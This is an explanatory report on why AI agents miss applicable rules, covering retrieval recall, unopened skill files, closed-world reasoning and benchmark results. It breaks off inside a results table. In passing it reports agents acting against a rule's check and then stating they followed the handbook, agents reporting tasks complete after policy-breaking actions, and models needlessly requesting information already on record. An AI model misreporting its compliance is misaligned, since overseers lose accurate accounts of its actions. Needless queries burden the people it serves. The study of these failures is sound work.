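# How an Agent Can Tell That It Has Missed a Relevant Norm

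## Missed norms and the ways they are lost

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records and placing orders. The organisations that run agents have norms for these actions. A norm is a requirement, prohibition or permission that bears on an action, and a written norm can also be called a rule. The rule book is the whole stored collection of rules that the operators expect an agent to follow and that the agent can search. A rule is applicable when the facts of the case meet its conditions. An agent misses a norm when an applicable norm plays no part in its decision because the norm, or the fact that triggers it, never reached the agent.

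Suppose a company asks its purchasing agent to renew the contract for a staff wellness app. The company's rule book has 1,200 clauses, and five of them apply to the renewal. For each order, the agent retrieves only some of the clauses. Retrieval means selecting a few items from a large collection, usually by their similarity to a query. Here the agent retrieves 20 clauses, including four of the five that apply. The one it misses requires legal sign-off whenever a supplier stores health data. This supplier does store health data, but the agent complies with the four clauses it has and renews the contract without asking a lawyer.

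Two standard measures describe such a search. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the search found, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Precision is the share of the items found that are relevant, here 4 of 20, or 20%. Twenty clauses drawn at random would on average contain less than a tenth of one applicable clause, so by most standards this was a good search. The low precision did little harm, since it only made the agent read sixteen clauses it did not need. The damage came from the missing fifth of the recall, and that is the figure the agent cannot work out for itself. It can compute precision by reading the 20 clauses and counting. To compute recall it would need the number of applicable clauses in the whole rule book, and an agent that knew there were five would have kept looking. (Lawyers who review documents come at the same unknown from the other end, by sampling the unread pile to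 estimate its elusion rate, the share of discarded items that are in fact relevant.)

### Where a rule gets lost

Some rules are missing from the rule book before any search begins. Perhaps the company's lawyers have always wanted to see contracts that involve health data, and everyone in purchasing knows it, but no clause records it. Or perhaps somebody wrote the rule in an email and nobody added it to the rule book. In either case, an agent could read all 1,200 clauses and not find the rule.

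An agent's search can miss a rule that is in its store, as happened to the wellness agent. Shanmugam and Deb's *Why AI Agents Get the Right Facts but the Wrong Answer* gives an illustrative case from customer service. An agent rejects the return of a washing machine, correctly citing the general 90-day policy. But the product catalogue classes the machine as a major appliance, which has a 120-day window, and a separate wiki page limits that extension to purchases over $500 by Gold or Platinum members. The customer paid $899 and has Gold membership, so the return was valid. The customer had asked about a broken washing machine, which does not resemble a passage on product classes or membership tiers. Shanmugam and Deb distinguish this from a storage failure, in which the system's map of its own policies has no place for the membership condition. Adding more customer records does not fix a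 storage failure, because the records cannot supply the missing rule.

An agent may also find a rule through search but never load it. Loading means opening and reading a rule or instruction file that the agent could reach. For example, an agent may see a file on supplier data in its search results and carry on without opening it. Some evidence suggests that access to the right material is far from enough. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) placed 11 models in workspaces where they could search and open rule documents and case files in six domains, including procurement. It then sorted the failed runs of the best model, GPT-6.1-Sol, by the earliest decisive error. In 54.9% of the failures, the model settled on the wrong set of rules although the relevant evidence was available. Runs that had missed the evidence itself went into a separate category. Because the 54.9% category does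 not separate rules the model never loaded from rules it read and wrongly set aside, the figure is not a rate of unopened files.

An agent can also miss a norm when it has read the rule but lacks the fact that triggers it. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), called a norm categorical if it applies whenever there is an opportunity to do the thing it concerns, and hypothetical if it needs some further condition, like an order to shut a window if it starts raining. The legal sign-off clause is hypothetical. Suppose the agent had retrieved it, but the purchasing record described the supplier only as "employee engagement software". The agent would have had the text of the rule but no reason to think it applied. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the model cannot see the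 fact that matters to the policy. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. The test hides the fact on purpose, so it does not measure how often such facts are missing in ordinary work.

Finally, an agent may read the rule, know the facts and still apply the rule incorrectly. For example, it might decide that the supplier's privacy notice counts as legal sign-off. This failure is apparently common, but it is not a missed norm. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests agents that work with a handbook of standing rules in their context, and the leading model fails 63.8% of the tasks. Agents frequently ran the check that a rule called for and then acted against its result, and nearly every failed run ended with a confident statement that the agent had followed the handbook. Yuan and colleagues measured application separately by giving the models a verified set of rules. The best average score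 was 60.43% overall and 43.14% in procurement. The best average score for finding the rules and their connections in the original documents was 62.47% overall and 57.78% in procurement. A judge model graded these answers for correctness, so the last two figures do not measure recall, the share of the rules that the agent found.

Misapplying a norm and missing it may have the same outcome for the company, a renewed contract that no lawyer has seen. The two are kept separate because better search doesn't help an agent that already has the rule. A reviewer can also catch misapplication by comparing the rule in the agent's log with the action that followed, which isn't possible when the agent missed the norm, because the log then contains no rule.

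### Why "none found" does not mean "none applies"

A no-rule judgment is an agent's conclusion that no rule in the rule book applies to the action it is about to take. The wellness agent makes a narrow judgment of this kind when it finds rules about the renewal and concludes that none requires a lawyer. Its evidence is that the search returned no clause requiring one, but the search would have returned the same 20 clauses, or nearly the same ones, if the company had never written such a clause.

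Going ahead does not expose the mistake either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that execute any well-formed request, including one to cancel a reservation that policy makes non-refundable. The cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report the job complete. A purchasing system designed the same way would accept the renewal.

What an agent can conclude from an empty result depends on whether it assumes the source is complete. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised for databases in 1978, anything missing from the record counts as false. People read train timetables this way, and conclude that there is no 3 a.m. train if none is listed. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing from the record is unknown. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) adds a locally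 closed version, in which absence counts as false only for the kinds of fact that somebody has declared complete. In one of its examples, the record shows that a software service has passed its unit tests, but it contains no entry on deployment approval. Given these same facts, the answer to whether the service has approval is "no" if the record of approvals is complete and "unknown" if it is not.

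The purchasing agent faces this question with both the supplier's record and the 20 retrieved clauses. If it treats the record as complete, it will take a missing entry on health data to mean that the supplier stores none, and conclude that the sign-off clause doesn't apply, even if it has read the clause. If it treats the retrieved clauses as complete, it will take a missing clause on legal review to mean that no review is required.

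Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an exact condition for when absence justifies a "no". The evidence must be complete over the scope it describes, and that scope must contain the whole scope of the question. In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title. The same list of titles, none containing the phrase, could come from three sources. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" if they come from a complete index of the main track alone, because the question covered every track.

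The wellness case has the same structure. Here S(q) is all 1,200 clauses, and the 20 retrieved clauses are a partial sample. Reading the entire purchasing chapter would give complete evidence about that chapter but would miss a sign-off clause filed under data protection. Only a check of the whole rule book justifies the conclusion that "no clause requires legal review", and even that conclusion doesn't cover unwritten norms.

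Language models do not reliably make this distinction. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six models the same facts under each of the three assumptions, stated the assumption in the prompt, and counted a scenario as correct only if all three answers were right. On scenarios where the answer should change with the assumption, scores ranged from 18.23% for Llama 4 Scout to 99.31% for Llama 4 Maverick. The top score suggests that the questions are fair and that current models can do the task. Models erred in both directions when they had to combine a complete source with a partial one. DeepSeek V4 Flash read absence from the partial source as a "no" in 29.70% of the cases that should have stayed open, and Llama 4 Scout failed to answer "no" in 71.07% of the cases where the complete source justified it.

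Those prompts stated which source was complete. Search results usually have no such label, so the model has to infer coverage from the kind of source. Min and colleagues also tested this case across three model families. The models often recognised complete evidence without a label, but they also tended to treat unlabelled partial evidence as if it covered the question. Changing the prompt mostly replaced unjustified "no" answers with unjustified "unknown" ones. I expect models to make the same mistake with a list of 20 retrieved clauses.

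### Weak and strong permission

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, has its own version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the traditional scheme, in which an act is permissible if and only if its opposite is not obligatory, so permission is the absence of a prohibition. In symbols, PE p = ¬OB ¬p, where PE stands for "it is permissible that" and OB for "it is obligatory that".

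Von Wright had once held this view but came to think it seriously wrong. He argued that new kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, so there will always be acts that a rule-giver has never considered. He therefore distinguished weak permission from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it. It is strongly permitted if it is also subject to the authority's norms, which roughly means that the authority considered it and decided to allow it. On his account, a weak permission is not a norm.

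Strong and weak permissions require different evidence. The agent can establish a strong permission by finding the clause that grants it, such as one stating that staff may renew existing subscriptions without a new tender. It may still have missed an exception, as with the washing machine. No clause records a weak permission. To establish that it has a weak permission to renew without legal sign-off, the agent has to show that nothing in the rule book prohibits this, which again requires complete coverage.

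Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, writes weak permission as a rule for a logic program, which concludes that X is weakly permitted if the attempt to derive an obligation to the contrary fails. The result depends on which rules the attempt can use, and one more clause is enough to cancel the permission. The agent cannot derive a duty to obtain legal sign-off from the 20 retrieved clauses, but it can from all 1,200, given the fact about health data. Governatori also notes that a norm whose conditions do not hold can be treated as if there were no norm. This is sound when the conditions really are unmet, but an agent that merely lacks the fact about health data would reach the same permission even if it had retrieved the prohibiting clause.

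Even an agent that has read every rule could be unable to conclude that it is permitted to act, because the rules may conflict. In 2019 maritime law obliged the rescue ship Sea-Watch 3 to help vessels in distress nearby, while an Italian government decree banned it from rescuing migrants in certain waters. Governatori proves that when two norms conflict like this and nothing determines which one prevails, weak permission does not follow under several standard ways of interpreting logic programs.

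Some rule books contain a rule about their own gaps. Von Wright calls a system of norms closed if it includes a norm permitting everything the system does not forbid. Without a rule of this kind, the system is open. A system can also be closed in the opposite way, by forbidding any act it does not expressly permit. Many purchasing policies plausibly work like this, forbidding any spending that no rule authorises. Under such a policy, an agent that searches for a permission and finds none should stop. The dangerous norm to miss is an exception that withdraws a permission the agent has already found.

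An agent that cannot establish that it has covered every relevant norm has two honest options. It can abstain, which means declining to answer or act because it has too little information, or it can state how confident it is. Stated confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent's judgments turn out to be right. If the agent reports 90% confidence in each of a hundred judgments that no rule applies, about ninety should be right, so its confidence must fall as the probability that it missed a rule rises.

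Abstaining too readily also causes problems. In a variant of their test, Belardinelli and colleagues had the models approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. Five of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where a complete record already showed that they should deny the request. A purchasing agent that did this would keep asking people questions whose answers are already in their own records.

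## Why search fails to return the rule that applies

The wellness company's rule book contained the sign-off clause and the agent searched it, but the clause did not come back. An agent like this would normally use similarity search, which has four steps:

1. Software cuts the rule book into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
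2. When a case comes up, the agent writes a query, such as "renew staff wellness app for one year". The embedding model turns the query into a vector as well.
3. Software measures how close the query's vector is to the vector of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. The search returns the k closest passages, 20 in the wellness example, and leaves out the rest.

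In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) write the result of a similarity search as Top-k sim(emb(x), emb(c)), where x is the case, c ranges over the passages, emb is the embedding model and sim is cosine similarity. The agent needs every rule r whose condition, cond(r), holds for x, but the formula has no term for that condition. The search also returns k passages even when no rule applies, so the agent rarely sees an empty result.

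Search can miss the rule that applies because a rule describes a type of case, while the agent searches with one instance of it. The sign-off clause mentions suppliers, health data and legal approval, and the order mentions a wellness app, a renewal date and a price. Someone who knows that wellness apps record sleep and heart rate can see the connection, but the two texts share few words. A clause on renewing software subscriptions has much more in common with the order and will probably rank higher, whether or not it applies. *RIMRULE* (2026), which describes a method for learning and retrieving an agent's rules, notes that general-purpose embeddings have trouble with varied wording and with small differences in what rules mean. Two clauses that differ only in covering purchases above or below $10,000 could have almost the same vector.

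The agent's choice of query matters too. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated customer-service tasks at a bank whose products, procedures and policies fill 698 documents. Each task required 18.6 documents on average, and the agents could search as often as they liked. With the same embedding model, Claude 4.5 Opus retrieved 57% of the required documents at some point in the task, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off retrieved only 28%. This gap came from the agents, not the search tool. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may search better. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions. In one task, a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, although the documents also covered referral programmes for other accounts.

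Even a well-chosen query can fail because of a geometric limit. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for vectors of any fixed length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return as its top k. In the simplest case, where three clauses are points on a line, the two closest to a query are always neighbours, so no query can return the two outer clauses as its top two. Vectors with hundreds of numbers allow far more combinations, but not all of them. The proof concerns searches that must return exactly the right set, so it does not rule out all five wellness clauses appearing in a list of 20. It also gives no way to predict which kinds of combination will fail.

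### Similar text and applicable rules

Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference between similarity and applicability with Wikipedia's neutrality policy. A language model has to revise a sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization" to comply with the policy. Similarity search ranks a passage on how to describe political movements first, because the passage and the sentence are both about politics. The rule that applies is about attribution, and it forbids asserting a disputed characterisation in Wikipedia's own voice. It ranks low because it has little in common with the sentence on the surface.

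Their alternative is to ask about the condition directly. A language model first splits the policy into single rules, each with a condition and an action. For each new case, a model then goes through the rules one at a time and judges, yes or no, whether the case satisfies the condition. The model does not see the actions, because seeing them tends to make it favour rules whose actions look appealing.

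Sun and colleagues tested this on 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as not neutral. They varied both the unit of search (passages or single rules) and the method of selection, and a judge model decided whether each rewritten sentence fixed the violation. With Qwen3-30B as the model doing the rewriting, the share of violations fixed was:

| Unit of search | Similarity search | Applicability check |
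|---|---|---|
| Passages | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Single rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

The gap in the bottom row amounts to 11 sentences out of 107. The applicability check also supplied more rules, 32.6 per case against 21.0, which may have contributed. But increasing the number of passages similarity search returned from five to 20 lowered its score from 57.0% to 53.3%. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the model every rule, it fixed 62.6% of the sentences. That recovered most of the difference, which suggests that similarity search did badly mainly because it left out rules the model needed.

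The wording of the question to the judge also affects the score. With DeepSeek-V4 doing the rewriting, the applicability check, which asks whether each rule's condition holds, scored 68.2%. The score fell to 63.6% when a language model judged whether each rule was relevant instead.

Similarity search works better where rules and cases use the same vocabulary. Sun and colleagues also tried PEP 8, the style guide for the Python programming language, whose rules refer to things that appear in the code itself, such as imports, spaces and names. On an automatic style checker, the applicability check scored 9.36 out of 10 and the best similarity search scored 9.21.

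An applicability check needs one judgment per rule, so the wellness company would have to make 1,200 judgments on every order. The check never drops a clause just because it ranks low, but it can still miss one if the model misjudges the clause's condition or doesn't have the fact that triggers it. Putting the entire rule book into the model's context is easier to set up, and it almost matched the applicability check on Wikipedia's policy, which yields about 120 rules. It did much worse on the bank's 698 documents, where Shi and colleagues found that success peaked at about 12%, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that searched.

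### How often a search returns the governing rule

The Wikipedia test measured the quality of the rewriting, which is only indirect evidence about missed rules. In *When Retrieval Metrics Mislead*, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) counted the misses directly, using τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. The tasks come with distinct written assertions, 122 for the airline and 51 for the retailer. Some are rules, such as one against offering compensation unless the customer asks for it, and others state facts about particular bookings. For each decision, one assertion counts as the governing rule. The researchers ranked all the assertions by their similarity to what the agent knew just before it acted, and recorded the governing rule's rank.

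Search ranked the governing rule first in only 7% of 85 airline decisions. The researchers also compared four retrieval models. Three compare vectors, and the fourth reads the query together with each assertion and scores the pair. Depending on the model, the governing rule was in the top five for 18% to 24% of 50 airline cases and 55% to 60% of 40 retail cases. Five assertions drawn at random would include it about 4% of the time for airline cases and 10% for retail cases.

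Recall at a fixed cut-off falls as the rule book grows, so the lower figure for the airline does not mean that the search worked less well there. With the same kind of query, the governing rule typically came about a tenth of the way down the list in both domains. That is around 5th place out of 51, but around 12th out of 122, well outside the top five. If the same held for the wellness company's 1,200 clauses, a governing rule would typically come around 120th, and the agent reads only 20.

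More elaborate searches helped somewhat with the airline but not with the retailer. Expanding the query and combining two kinds of search raised the airline's top-five figure to 38%. Another design, which first picked a section and then looked for the clause inside it, lowered the retail figure to 35% because it missed the governing rule whenever it picked the wrong section.

Results also depended on what the rule told the agent to do. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein sorted the 85 airline decisions into three groups and checked one retrieval model's top five:

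| Correct decision | Cases | Governing rule in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | 24 | 0% |
| Verify something first | 43 | 5% |
| Refuse the action | 18 | 50% |

They suggest that prohibitions may be easier to find because their wording is more distinctive. The groups are small, but if the pattern holds, the wellness agent could easily miss the legal sign-off rule, which requires a check before acting. This search almost never found rules of that kind.

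### Good decisions without the governing rule

Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein then tested how much these misses harm the decision. They trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to read a summary of each situation and choose between allow, verify and refuse. In training, the summary always included the governing rule. At test time, they replaced the rule with other text. They scored the results by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each decision and averages the three scores. A perfect classifier scores 1.

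| Text in the rule's place | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Governing rule | 0.604 |
| Top search result | 0.580 |
| Random other assertion | 0.315 |
| Nothing | 0.206 |

The top search result was the governing rule only 7% of the time, but the classifier did almost as well when given that result as when given the governing rule. The estimate is very uncertain because the 85 decisions come from only 15 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.233 to a gain of 0.207, so the researchers say only that they detected no loss. With some other training settings, the classifier did worse with the top result than with the governing rule, by about 0.15.

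The hit rate is low partly because exact-match recall counts only the governing rule, even when a different rule would be enough to reach the right decision. Of the 79 top results that were not the governing rule, an annotator judged that 10 were sufficient for the right decision, 10 were partially relevant, and 59 did not apply to the case at all. Adding the 10 sufficient results to the six exact matches raises the hit rate from 7% to 19%. The higher figure may be generous, since the annotator knew the correct decision.

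The classifier was therefore given an inapplicable text for many of its decisions. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein think it could tolerate such text as long as the text fitted the situation. The top search results were no closer in meaning to the governing rule than random assertions were, but they were much closer to the customer's request. They were also about twice as long, which may have helped. The low score with no text is hard to interpret because the classifier had never been given a summary without a rule.

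These results show that exact-match recall is a poor guide to how often decisions are correct, and the researchers recommend reporting the decision score alongside it. Recall is still the better measure of whether an agent has missed a norm. A classifier that chooses "verify" because the situation looks like one that needs checking has not found the rule and cannot identify what to verify. The wellness agent would have to find the rule that a lawyer must approve the contract, not, for example, one that requires the finance team to confirm the budget.

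The classifier was also weak, recognising only 40% of the cases that called for verification even when it had the governing rule. A model that made better use of the rule might lose more when the rule is missing. Finally, τ-bench's assertions are short sentences, and real policy documents could be easier or harder to search.

### Prerequisites, exceptions and cross-references

Many cases need several rules that depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues' RuleTrek benchmark contains 240 such cases, averaging nine rules each. The 11 models had up to 30 minutes per case to search and open files, so they could recover from a poor query, but the best score for identifying the rules was still the 62.47% already mentioned.

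When the models had to both find and apply the rules, their average score fell from 76.5 in cases with at most three rules to 23.6 in cases with at least 14. It also fell as chains of dependent rules got longer, from 62.3 when the longest chain had at most one link to 26.4 when it had at least five.

Compounding errors could explain much of the decline as the number of rules grows. An agent that handles each rule correctly 91% of the time will get three rules right in about 75% of cases and 14 rules right in about 27%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark's scores also reflect the quality of the reasoning. The number of rules also doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-6.1-Sol scored 85.89 on tax cases, which averaged 12 rules, and 26.92 on procurement cases, which averaged about nine.

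One of the tax cases shows how an agent can miss a prerequisite. Qwen3.8-Flash had to calculate the tax on a return with a short-term loss of $5,000 and a long-term gain of $35,000. It found the worksheet rules for taxing capital gains, but not the rule elsewhere in the source files that requires combining the two amounts first. It therefore entered a loss of $5,000 instead of a gain of $30,000, and calculated a tax of $16,564 instead of $15,644. It spent several more steps checking but did not find the mistake. When Yuan and colleagues gave the same model the complete set of rules, it reached the correct answer in six steps.

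When one rule applies only through another, no single search based on the case may find both. Suppose the wellness company had written its requirement as two clauses. The first defines any supplier storing health data as a "category A supplier", and the second requires a lawyer's approval for contracts with category A suppliers. Nothing in the order resembles the second clause, so the agent has to find the definition, apply it, and then search again for "category A supplier". If each search has an 80% chance of success, both succeed only 64% of the time. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in a test with 1,000 rules, a single search could not capture rules that interact, and errors built up over repeated searches.

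Cross-references in legal texts can also keep a search from finding the rule that applies. Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, give the example of a passage that reimburses the police for their costs "in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)". Paragraph 4(1) covers officers who fail to complete their training through their own fault. A search for whose costs are reimbursed when an officer does this may miss the passage about the police, because it mentions neither training nor fault. Jalocha and Michelsen built sets of such questions from Danish and Polish legal documents, leaving out those that a search without context could already answer. In their strongest method, a language model adds a short explanation to each passage before the search. With this method, the right passage was in the top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones.

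*ComplianceNLP* (2026) analyzes 40 full or partial gaps in regulatory compliance that its detection system missed. In 29% of them, the obligation was clear only to a reader who followed three or more cross-references. In another 35%, the text implied a requirement without stating it in words like "must" or "shall", so a search that relies on such words would miss it too.

Agents can overlook exceptions because they have already found a rule that seems to answer the question. In the washing machine case, the agent had found the general 90-day policy and had no obvious reason to look up product classes and membership tiers. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their cybersecurity cases, where models often identified a general requirement but overlooked controls that apply only under specific conditions. In cases based on a game, models merged the separate rules for different travel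 speeds into one.

Some of these losses are not search failures. Rule-selection errors, which include missed dependencies and exceptions, made up 54.9% of GPT-6.1-Sol's failures. Better ranking alone would not fix them, because the relevant material was already available.

A rule can also start to apply partway through a task. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the order of the two requests matters. Many agents handled them in the order the customer raised them. An agent that searched for rules only at the start, before there was any dispute, would have had little reason to look for this one.

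### Searching with a rule's conditions

Some systems make more use of a rule's structure. *RIMRULE* describes rules and situations with the same set of labelled fields, filters out tool rules whose scope does not match the available tools, and ranks the rest by comparing the fields. For the wellness company, a field for the type of data a supplier holds could link the order to the sign-off clause, if somebody had filled it in correctly.

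*From Events to Reasoning* (2026) treats a rule that matches in meaning as only a candidate. Before using the rule, the system checks that recorded facts satisfy its premises and that the objects, units, times and exceptions are right. This keeps an agent from applying a rule that merely looks relevant. But the check can only remove candidates, so it cannot recover a rule that the search never returned.

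*RuleMem* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to improve the search for evidence when answering questions about long conversations. Suppose the question is why Alice was absent from a meeting, and the only relevant record is that she booked a vacation. Similarity search may miss this record because it has little in common with the question. RuleMem has previously learned from the conversations that people with travel plans may be unable to attend events. It matches the question to the rule's conclusion, being unable to attend, and then searches for the rule's condition, travel plans. A language model removes results about the wrong person.

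Zeng and colleagues tested this guided search on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. It raised average recall from 0.56 to 0.79 across the memory systems they compared, but it can also lead to wrong answers. In one conversation, a speaker says a volunteer position requires no interview, but RuleMem retrieved the rule that friendly and polite people may pass an interview and answered that there would be one.

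The gain in recall is for facts from conversations, not for rules. Once the wellness agent had the sign-off clause, it could use the same method, because it could work out from the clause's condition that it should search the supplier's record for health data. But to find a rule, Zeng and colleagues compare the question with each rule's conclusion by cosine similarity, the kind of search that missed the sign-off clause.

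## Why agents leave available rules unopened

An agent may find the right file in a search but never read the rule inside it. Search results and catalogues often show only a name and a short description, so the agent has to open the file to see the text. RuleTrek did not count unopened files separately, but research on skills gives a direct count. A skill is a folder of instructions that an agent can consult for one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or checking code for security flaws.

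*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how an agent loads skills on demand, in three stages:

1. At the start, the agent sees the name and description of every installed skill.
2. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens that skill's main instruction file.
3. If the instructions refer to further files, the agent opens the ones it needs.

The model must decide from the description alone whether to go from the first stage to the second. There are good reasons for this design. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a longer context does not reliably improve performance and that detailed instructions can distract a model. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that loading skills on demand used less text and made agents more reliable than loading them all in full, although it took longer. But an agent doesn't know in advance how many skills a task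 needs, so it can't tell whether it has stopped too early. It can also easily miss exceptions, because they usually appear only in the full instructions.

Suppose the wellness company stored its rules this way and put the sign-off clause in a file described as "Requirements for suppliers that process sensitive data". The purchasing agent reads this line among hundreds of others, thinks of the app as ordinary office software, and opens the file on subscription renewals instead. As with a failed search, nothing later is likely to correct the mistake. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes how an agent falls back on general reasoning and any other documentation it has when no skill matches its task. An agent that overlooks a matching skill does the same.

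### What happens as the library grows

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether agents still open the right skills when many others are installed. They used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies each task with files, an automatic check of the result, and one to seven relevant skills. They kept these fixed and varied only the number of irrelevant skills, drawn at random from a public skill market. Three models attempted every task three times with each number of irrelevant skills. The prompt required the models to check for a matching skill before running any commands.

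In a separate test, the same models saw the same list of descriptions and had to name up to five skills that would be useful for the task, without doing it.

| Irrelevant skills added | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant skills opened during the task | 73.6% | 68.2% | 53.3% | 27.4% |
| Runs that opened no skill at all | 9.3% | 12.7% | 27.3% | 51.6% |
| Relevant skills named when only choosing | 98.4% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 73.9% |
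| Tasks solved | 51.6% | 54.3% | 49.4% | 38.6% |

Liu and colleagues call this decline skill routing collapse, where routing means deciding which skills to load. With 1,000 irrelevant skills in the list, the agents opened about a quarter of the relevant skills, although the models could pick out about three quarters of them from the same list. The gap was largest for GLM-5, which opened 20.9% and named 82.5%. The descriptions were therefore usually good enough for the models to identify the right skills.

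Naming a skill is easier than opening it, because opening takes an extra step in the middle of a task. Even with no irrelevant skills installed, the agents left about a quarter of the relevant ones unopened. The extra step accounts for some of the gap between naming and opening at 1,000 skills, but by then the gap had grown from 25 percentage points to more than 46.

With 1,000 irrelevant skills available, the agents opened fewer skills overall, but most of those they opened were relevant (76% to 89%, depending on the model). Even on tasks with a single relevant skill, the share of relevant skills they opened fell from 91.9% to 38.0%. On tasks with four or more, which are closer to the wellness case with its five applicable clauses, it fell from 58.8% to 14.8%.

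Three commercial models showed the same pattern on 37 of the tasks. The share of relevant skills opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77.4% to 43.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 76.2% to 49.3% for GPT-5.4. All three models have newer versions, which may do better. *SkillBrowser* (2026) reports a steeper fall on questions that require a mathematical theorem. Qwen3.6-Plus loaded the skill it needed 71.2% of the time when it saw four descriptions and 7.1% when it saw 512.

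*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also used SkillsBench, with libraries of five to 100 skills, but its results look quite different. As the library grew, the share of opened skills that were relevant fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, or roughly 29 irrelevant skills for each relevant one at the largest size. The agents still found between 54% and 74% of the relevant skills.

The two studies differ less on missed skills than this suggests. Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which opened 57.9% and 51.8% of the relevant skills when Liu and colleagues tested them with 100 irrelevant ones. The studies disagree mainly about how many irrelevant skills agents open, and that number probably depends on the software around the model and on what each study counted as opening a skill. Jiang and colleagues did not test libraries of 1,000 skills, where the collapse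 was worst. For a rule book, opening too many files is the safer error, since it takes extra time but doesn't make the agent miss a rule.

### Task success hides the loss

A company that tracked only completed tasks would have noticed little of this at first. With 100 irrelevant skills, the share of relevant skills opened fell by 20 points, but the share of tasks solved fell by only two. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, Claude Opus 4.6 opened less than a third of the relevant ones but still solved 62.2% of its tasks, against 64.9% with no irrelevant skills. Capable agents can often work out what they would have learned from a skill. The measure is also lenient, since it counts a task as solved if any of the three runs succeeds.

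The three main models solved 29% of the tasks on average with no skills at all, so the relevant skills added about 22 points. The agents lost 13 of those points when the library grew to 1,000 skills. As a share of what the skills added, that loss is nearly as steep as the fall in loading. But a rule about legal sign-off doesn't help an agent renew a contract, so an agent could miss the rule every time without lowering its success rate.

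Liu and colleagues recommend tracking which skills agents load as well as whether the agents succeed. The share of runs in which an agent loads no skills is especially practical to track, because a company can count these runs without knowing which skills were relevant.

### Why agents stop opening files

The length of the 1,000-description list alone might explain the collapse. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the name, description and location of every irrelevant skill in ten tasks with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. In another test, they left the list intact but told the agent to consider, before starting work, which skills it needed.

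| Condition | Relevant skills opened | Runs that opened none |
|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant skills | 73.5% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 irrelevant skills | 18.6% | 62.2% |
| The same, with placeholders | 63.9% | 23.6% |
| The same, with instruction to plan first | 44.6% | 15.7% |

Placeholders restored most of the loading, so length was not the main problem. Masking only the descriptions worked almost as well, at 63.3%, while masking only the names gave 43.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that meaningful descriptions of irrelevant skills interfere with the choice. The test can't show exactly how, because it also made the choice trivial by leaving only the relevant entries readable.

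The instruction to plan first helped less. In their first response, the agents named only 39.9% of the relevant skills, compared with 70.6% when the same models only had to choose skills. The text they saw was nearly the same in both cases, so starting the task seems to compete with choosing the skills. Some agents also failed to follow their own plans. In a task on adaptive cruise control, GLM-5's plan was to load three skills, on control loops, vehicle motion and performance metrics. It opened only the first, and the run failed.

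Liu and colleagues suggest that a model uses skill descriptions differently when it only has to choose a skill than when it is carrying out a task. When choosing, it compares each description with the task once. During the task, every description becomes a standing instruction to load the skill if a certain situation arises, and the agent has to keep track of a thousand of these while it works. This is their interpretation of the agents' behaviour, and they did not examine the models' internal processing. If they are right, a list of rules would be hard for an agent to handle, since most rules are already instructions of this kind.

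### Choosing the files before the work starts

The obvious remedy is to make the choice a separate step. Before the task begins, a preselector picks up to five skills, and the agent then sees only those. Liu and colleagues compared three preselectors. In one, a language model reads the whole list. Another uses similarity search. The third combines the two: a model writes several short queries, similarity search collects candidates for each, and the model chooses among them. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the results were:

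| Preselector | Relevant skills shown to the agent | Relevant skills opened | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.4% | 38.6% |
| Language model | 73.9% | 62.0% | 51.6% |
| Similarity search | 74.1% | 58.6% | 46.5% |
| Combined | 81.9% | 67.1% | 52.8% |

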